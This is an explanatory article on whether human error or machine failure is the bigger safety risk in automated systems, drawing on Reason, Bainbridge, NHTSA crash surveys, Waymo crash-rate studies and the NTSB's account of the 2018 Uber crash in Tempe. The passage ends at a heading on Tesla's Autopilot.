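# Human error and ambiguous instructions as the main safety risk in autonomous systems

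## What counts as human error in an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that does work people once did by hand, with little moment-to-moment control by a person. Examples include autopilots, driver-assistance systems, air-defence batteries, hospital software that suggests a diagnosis, and AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. People still design these systems, maintain them and tell them what to do, and often a supervisor has the job of watching the system and stepping in when it fails. Human error is an action or omission by any of these people that departs from what the person intended or the task required.

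Many engineers, companies and officials hold that human errors, along with inattention and unclear instructions, do more harm than anything the machine does on its own. High accident figures underlie this view. *State of science*, a review of some sixty years of research on human error (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), reports that safety-critical industries commonly attribute between 50% and 90% of their accidents to human failure, and a much-repeated American figure for drivers is 94%. Such figures are then used to argue for replacing people with automation, or for stricter rules and punishments.

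The view that human error is the main safety risk combines three claims that need different evidence. The involvement claim is that a person's error is among the causes of most accidents. The prevention claim is that removing or correcting the human part would prevent most of the harm. The comparison claim is that people are more dangerous than the machine's own decisions. A tally of accident causes supports only the involvement claim. The prevention claim requires evidence of what would happen without the person, including the accidents that people quietly prevent. The comparison claim requires a count of the harm that starts with people and the harm that starts with the machine, which means deciding what to attribute to the machine and what to the people who built it.

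### Slips, mistakes and latent errors

Much of the vocabulary for classifying errors comes from the Manchester psychologist James Reason. A slip is a failure to carry out a sound plan, usually because attention has wandered, as when a driver means to indicate but switches on the wipers. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving the house with the oven on. In a mistake, the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong, as when a traveller catches a train that goes somewhere else. As Read and colleagues summarise the scheme, mistakes come either from misapplying a rule (using a good rule in the wrong situation, or using a bad rule) or from reasoning with incomplete knowledge. Reason treats violations, such as routine rule-breaking or sabotage, as a separate category.

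Different types of error need different remedies. During the Second World War, the American B-17 bomber had an unusual number of crash landings. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the Army Air Force, found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, side by side, and used in succession during the busiest minutes of the flight. Pilots who meant to retract the flaps were retracting the wheels. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control. Read and colleagues write that these errors virtually disappeared after this and related work on cockpit controls. The errors were slips, meaning that the pilots already knew what to do but did something else by mistake, so telling them to be more careful would have been the wrong remedy.

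A pilot may move the wrong switch because someone else put two identical switches next to each other. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguishes the active and latent failures involved in such cases. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, typically made by the people at the controls. Latent failures are decisions or actions by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff whose harm lies dormant, sometimes for years, until it combines with a local trigger. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, later preferred the phrase "latent conditions" because the decision behind one need not have been a mistake when it was made. The same article compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer of protection, whether an alarm, a procedure or a person, has holes that open, close and move, and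 harm gets through only when the holes in many layers line up.

Figures from nuclear power show how much the share of failures attributed to human error depends on whose errors are counted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. It classed 52% of them as human performance problems, 33% as design deficiencies and 7% as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added these up and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made, but operators initiated only about 8%. Deficient procedures or documentation made up 43% of the human performance problems, or roughly 22% of all causes. This was the largest item in the group, compared with 16% for failure to follow procedures.

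Human error accounts for either 92% or 8% of the same 387 causes, depending on whose errors one counts. If designers and manufacturers count, the involvement claim is close to trivial, because people made the whole plant and almost nothing can be attributed to the machine alone. If only operators count, the claim is false for this set of events. Anyone who quotes a percentage for human error should say whose errors it includes.

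### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examines why people at the controls of an automated plant might do badly just when it matters. It concerns process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to design the operator out. Designers also make errors, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected the figures were reluctant to publish them. Designers can also automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate, often with little thought for how to support a person in doing them.

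In an automated system, the operator still has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. A veteran who has spent a long time only monitoring may now control the plant like a novice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but they have neither.

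Operators' knowledge of a plant also fades without use, because they learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first supervisors of automated plants could draw on their experience as manual operators, but Bainbridge pointed out that later generations would not have that experience. Supervisors may also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a supervisor who has to act at once has minimal information.

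The operator still has to monitor the system, but vigilance experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with.

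Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. Systems that can be shut down simply and cheaply should shut themselves down, but this is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

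Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by some experiments, and it contains no accident counts. Her reasoning implies that as failures get rarer, the person who is supposed to catch them gets worse at it. She did not think automation always makes the operator worse, and she cites simulator research in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. More than forty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) build on her argument in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* and extend it to training, procedures and design.

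### How people and automation fail together

Bainbridge described what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only monitors a system loses awareness and skill but must suddenly take over. People who have followed a phone's directions for years face the same problem when the battery dies in a strange city.

A related problem, automation bias, can affect people whose skills are intact. It means following an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act on such evidence because the system has given no alert. For example, a cook might smell burning but leave the oven shut because the timer has not rung.

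A mode error is an input that would be right in one mode of a machine but is given while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. The person presses the usual keys but is mistaken about the machine's state, and the designer decides how easy that state is to see.

An underspecified instruction leaves open which action the speaker means, on which object, or how far the action may go. For example, someone asks a housemate to clear out the fridge and comes home to find that the housemate has also thrown out the food for dinner. The psychologist Donald Norman's 1981 model of action slips, which Read and colleagues include in their review, already lists errors that arise from ambiguous or incompletely specified intentions, along with mode errors. Norman was concerned with one person's own intentions. When one party has to convey an intention to another, it is harder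 to say whose error it was. The speaker left a gap, and the listener guessed when it would have been easy to ask. Most people would divide the blame for the missing dinner depending on how odd the guess was. The same applies when the listener is a machine, except that its designers also decided when it would stop and ask.

### The arithmetic of supervision

For a machine with a human supervisor, a simple formula connects all this to accident statistics:

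accident rate = machine failure rate × share of failures the supervisor misses

Take an invented machine that fails once in 100 hours, with an alert and well-practised supervisor who misses 10% of the failures. Accidents then happen once in 1,000 hours. Engineers improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 hours. The supervisor, who now sees a failure about once in five years of full-time work, misses 60% of them. Accidents fall to about one in 16,700 hours. Over a million hours the two periods compare like this:

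| | Old machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine failures | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 10% | 60% |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 60 |
| Accidents the supervisor averts | 9,000 | 40 |
| Share of accidents with a supervisor who missed the failure | 100% | 100% |

Every accident in both periods involved a supervisor who missed the failure. An investigator could truthfully report that human error played a part in all 60 accidents with the improved machine, and also in all 1,000 earlier ones, when the supervisor was six times less likely to miss a failure. The share of accidents that involve human error is 100% however often the supervisor misses failures, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous people are.

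The share of accidents that involve human error also doesn't measure how many accidents people prevent. Without the supervisor, the improved machine would have 100 accidents per million hours instead of 60, and the old machine would have had 10,000 instead of 1,000. People are involved in every accident, but there would be more accidents without them. The 40 that the supervisor prevents on the improved machine aren't recorded. Reason borrows a phrase from research on unusually safe organisations, which describes reliability as "a dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep making timely adjustments, and a non-event because nobody notices when things go well. A supervisor who never missed anything would prevent every accident, as would a machine that never failed, but Bainbridge's paper is largely a list of reasons why people can't supervise perfectly.

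The example favors automation because the machine became a hundred times more reliable. A supervisor who starts by missing 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse, so accidents had to fall by at least a factor of ten. A smaller improvement in reliability can increase accidents. If failures had dropped only to one in 300 hours while the missed share rose to the same 60%, accidents would have risen to one in 500 hours, twice the original rate. On these numbers, a machine that is reliable enough to make its supervisor inattentive but still fails fairly often is worse than the one it replaced. Bainbridge gives no figures for how fast the missed share rises, and it presumably differs a lot between a reactor and a car.

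The formula also omits accidents that a person starts, since it covers only those that begin with a machine failure and that a person fails to stop. A person can start an accident by giving a wrong or unclear instruction to a machine that then works perfectly, or by intervening when nothing is wrong. These accidents need a separate term, added to the product. The comparison claim depends on how large that term is relative to the machine's own failures. The usual percentages are not enough to settle it, because they count people who caused the problem together with people who failed to catch it.

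### Error as the start of an inquiry

Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed worker error until the law banned coupling by hand. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, takes this account from the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the main proponents of the systems view. On this view, an accident results from interactions among people, machines, rules and pressures, and a person's error itself needs to be explained.

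*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) offers an explanation of why investigations attribute 70% to 80% of accidents to operator error. Workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear plants, because the procedures do not fit the workload and the time available. This almost never causes trouble, but an investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will find one. Anyone who knows the outcome can also see which warning mattered. Following the rules can be a mistake too. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was to follow the procedures their utility had given them. Leveson observes that people consider operators who depart from procedure to be doing their job if they turn out to be right, but treat the same behaviour as the cause of the accident if they turn out to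 be wrong.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker summarizes the position in *The New View of Human Error*, a chapter of his *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. He writes that error is a symptom of deeper trouble, that it is systematically linked to people's tools and tasks, and that it is the starting point of an investigation, whereas older inquiries treated it as the conclusion. Makers of medical devices have adopted some of this in their terminology. Their international usability standard uses the term "use error" instead of "user error", on the reasoning that poorly designed interfaces cause such errors far more often than careless users do. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that the variability that engineers want to eliminate is what keeps systems running. Their example is an operating theatre where staff had to relabel, zero and rearrange a new patient monitor before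 every heart operation to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

Proponents of the systems view disagree about how much to trust the people present. Reason admires organisations such as aircraft carriers, where control passes to the experts on the scene in an emergency. Leveson replies that those experts may lack the information they need. Giving a supervisor a stop button also helps only if stopping is safe. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing because going around again is safe when the sky is nearly empty. At a busy city airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft dangerously close to others taking off on a crossing runway.

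This view has weaknesses. Reason conceded that his account of latent failures as "resident pathogens" was too vague to be a workable theory, and that it would fail if investigators could find the pathogens only after an accident. There is also no natural place to stop looking for causes, since an operator's error may be traced to the designer and the designer's choices to a budget, each of which has an explanation too. Reason still allowed for blame. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, and he wanted organisations to agree on how to distinguish those from the rest.

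## The claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes, and the record of driverless cars

The 94% figure for American drivers comes from a single survey. From 2005 to 2007, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent researchers to crash scenes across the country. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), they monitored emergency radio traffic so they could interview drivers and witnesses and inspect the vehicles before the road was cleared. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance was sent, and at least one light passenger vehicle was so damaged that it needed a tow. NHTSA weighted the final sample of 5,470 crashes to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

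### One reason per crash

The researchers normally gave each crash a single "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), the short summary that made the figure famous, defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, and often the last failure in the causal chain. The researchers assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, a vehicle in 2%, and the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

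Recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction or failing to look properly, made up about 41% of the drivers' critical reasons. Decision errors made up 33%, performance errors such as overcorrecting 11%, and sleep and similar failures 7%. The remaining 8% fell outside these categories. Decision errors include both misjudged gaps, which Reason would call mistakes, and illegal manoeuvres, which he would call violations.

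The report to Congress includes case files that show how the coding worked. On a rainy afternoon, a woman in a pickup truck accelerated to pass a minivan on an urban highway. The back of the truck slid, and the truck spun into a concrete barrier and then into the minivan. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. NHTSA uses this crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the file lists the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions", and the tyres only as an associated factor. In another case, a driver went past a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

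In Reason's terms, the worn tyres were a latent condition, and the rain and the overtaking triggered it. If a form has room for only one reason, usually the one closest to the impact, that reason will tend to be the driver, because a driver is nearly always doing something in the last seconds before a crash. Vehicle faults were less likely to be recorded, because the researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside and so mostly noticed problems with tyres and brakes.

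NHTSA warns in its summary that the critical reason should not be mistaken for the cause of a crash or for a finding of fault. A crash that needed several conditions to happen could have been prevented in several ways. New tyres, a slower driver or electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, might each have prevented the pickup crash. Because different remedies could prevent the same crash, the shares of crashes they could prevent may add up to well over 100%. Better cars and roads could therefore prevent many of the 94% of crashes attributed to drivers. NHTSA meant the survey to help it evaluate devices such as stability control.

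Officials repeated the figure without the caveat. US Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao said on television in 2018 that "94 percent of accidents occur because of human error", according to Streetsblog. NHTSA called the figure a "critical and tragic fact" on a web page about the benefits of automated vehicles, according to Vice.

In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Sentinel Colorado that the statistic was misleading and dangerous. She objected that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility" for improving safety, including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA removed the statistic from its website within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). When Streetsblog asked Homendy for the true percentage, she did not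 give one, but said that planners, engineers and regulators share the responsibility. She also complained that makers of automated vehicles had used the number to argue that their cars would fix the problem.

Homendy is right about what the number leaves out, but we can't tell from her criticism or from the survey alone how many crashes replacing the driver with a machine would prevent.

### The forecast of one third

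Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) tried to answer that question with the same survey data in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They reviewed the case files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the driver-related factors into five groups. A single crash could involve more than one group. They then imagined that every car on the road was driverless, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions.

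They assumed that such cars would prevent crashes in which the driver's only failing was not perceiving a hazard (23%) and crashes in which the driver was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated (10%). The other 67% could still happen. Bad planning or decisions, such as speeding, played a part in 41% of crashes, poor control of the vehicle in 23%, and wrong predictions about other road users in 17%.

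IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) says that driverless cars might prevent only around a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". A car that keeps to the speed limit and slows down when it can't see well would also avoid some of the other two-thirds. Mueller and colleagues warned designers to put safety ahead of what passengers might prefer.

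### Taxis with no driver

Driverless taxis now offer a more direct test. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars drive themselves within set conditions, with nobody at the wheel to supervise. Researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Unlike a sample of crashes, this comparison accounts for the accidents that people prevent, because a driver who brakes in time adds miles to the record but no crash.

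*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA and sorted them into 11 types. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. They weighted the benchmark toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and adjusted the injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

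The study found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 93% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to the extract Human Progress reprints. It also found 82% fewer crashes with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists and 74% fewer side-impact collisions. Kusano and colleagues found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

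Waymo has since extended the comparison on its safety page to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than the benchmark, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Injury crashes by type were as follows:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
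| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The reductions are similar to those in the earlier study, although Waymo has driven almost five times as far. Front-to-rear crashes had the smallest reduction and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

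In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using a different benchmark. Operators had to report incidents as slight as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers read each description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

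Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, 0.23 to 0.46 times as large depending on the method. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

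IIHS's forecast of one third was too low for Waymo, mainly because its condition did not hold. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and the drop in intersection crashes suggests that they also judge gaps better than people do. The comparison is inexact, however, because Mueller and colleagues imagined roads with only driverless cars, while Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, some of whom run into them.

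### How far Waymo's record reaches

Waymo selects and maps the areas where its cars operate. The published comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo still has limited mileage, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not correct for this difference.

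The choice of benchmark matters a lot in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's benchmark by almost half. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where it drives, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. The two sources also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by IIHS's. For all crashes that a person would report to the police, IIHS finds that Waymo's rate is 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few crashes.

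The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them is hard to calculate. Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the results. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

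About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty cars make a crash less harmful but cannot explain why there are so many fewer hard impacts.

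Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, and a couple more or fewer could be chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

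Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7, apparently because it relied on the operator's account. IIHS used such descriptions to judge that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, so that finding deserves some caution. The crash totals are more reliable because operators must report every alleged injury and every airbag deployment, and NHTSA can investigate reports that look inconsistent.

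### What goes wrong without a driver

A driverless car can't fall asleep or look at a phone, but its designers can still overlook something. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Crash statistics include this kind of failure only if a car hits someone. The NTSB has also opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not cope with floods, according to *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026).

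These are latent errors. A driver who misreads a school bus endangers the children at one stop, but a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet until the company corrects it. A correction that works also protects the whole fleet, whereas no company can correct human drivers all at once.

A person and a machine can both contribute to one accident. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The taxi dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not publish the mileage they needed, and Waymo's results can't be assumed to apply to other companies.

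People still help run these services. A Waymo car in an unusual situation can send a request to a remote assistant for more information about its surroundings, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The federal crash database uses the same code for remote assistance as for remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance. It also lists Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator, even though the company uses remote assistants. Crash figures therefore don't show how many accidents these assistants prevent, or how many they cause by giving a wrong answer.

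Remote assistance avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described, because the assistant responds to a request and doesn't have to spot a rare failure after hours of watching. But the car has to detect that it needs help. If its software misclassifies a stopped school bus as ordinary traffic, that error won't trigger a request.

### Involvement, prevention and comparison

The similarity between Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes and the older 94% figure is a coincidence, so one does not confirm the other. The 94% is the share of crashes in which the last recorded failure was the driver's, while the 95% is a difference in crashes per mile. The two measures can differ, as front-to-rear crashes show. Human error presumably plays a part in nearly all of them, yet Waymo reduced those with injuries by only 48%. In most rear-end crashes the driver behind makes the error, so replacing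 the driver in front can prevent only some of them.

NHTSA's survey supports the claim that driver error is involved in most crashes, but only in the sense that a driver usually had the last chance to avoid the crash. Waymo's record is much better evidence for the claims that replacing human drivers prevents crashes and that people drive less safely than automated systems. On city streets, Waymo's system, including its remote staff, has had about four-fifths fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. Even allowing for the choice of benchmark, people were clearly the more dangerous drivers in the places Waymo has operated at scale.

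That result does not apply to cars that do part of the driving while a person supervises. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that those systems pose different risks, because monotony makes drivers less attentive and many drivers trust the technology too much.

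## Drivers who stopped watching: the Uber crash in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

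### The last six seconds in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's logs and a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
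| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
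| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

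The software detected Herzberg early enough to avoid her but could not predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how that class of object usually moves. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

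Once the software recognised the emergency, it waited another second by design, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g. It gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator that it was waiting. If the maximum braking the system allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car did not brake hard, even to soften the impact.

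Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. At the deceleration police measured on that road, it could have stopped in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could also have helped, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car was driving itself. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test laboratory, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

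Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

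### One probable cause, one prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted by her phone. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against what it called automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

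Uber's test division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then replaced the second person with a tablet, which let it run more cars but sometimes required the remaining operator to look away from the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. Those reviews found 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received an award for her performance.

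The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city had put up signs telling people not to cross there, and after the crash it replaced the bricks with rocks.

In Reason's terms, Vasquez's failure was active and most of the others were latent. Naming one probable cause has the same weakness as NHTSA's "critical reason", because an attentive operator, the Volvo's emergency braking or better software could each have prevented the death. Uber changed all three before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second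 delay and made the software store an object's previous positions. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney from outside the area reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In her letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasoning (Polk, 2019). According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

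Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). They also argued that once Uber put a single person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

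### Experiments on watching and taking over

Laboratory research supports part of the lawyers' argument. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people in a simple flight simulator to track a target and manage fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that people check a steady machine less when they have something else to do. Vasquez had few other official duties, but she had a phone that could take her attention.

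Even a willing driver may need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at motorway speed and sometimes prompted them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average when they had been reading. Nothing was wrong on the road, so the longest times don't show how people react in an emergency. But even the shortest time was longer than the 1.2 seconds left in Tempe when the software detected that the car was about to hit someone.

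Even drivers who are watching the road may fail to prevent a crash. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in a car that drove itself almost perfectly. After the car had followed another vehicle for half an hour, that vehicle swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. This is a form of automation bias, and a system that only checks where drivers are looking cannot detect it.

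Studies of people driving their own cars have had similar results. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites several that found drivers were more likely to use phones or other devices, and looked away for longer, when the car was steering itself. Partial automation means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

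### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

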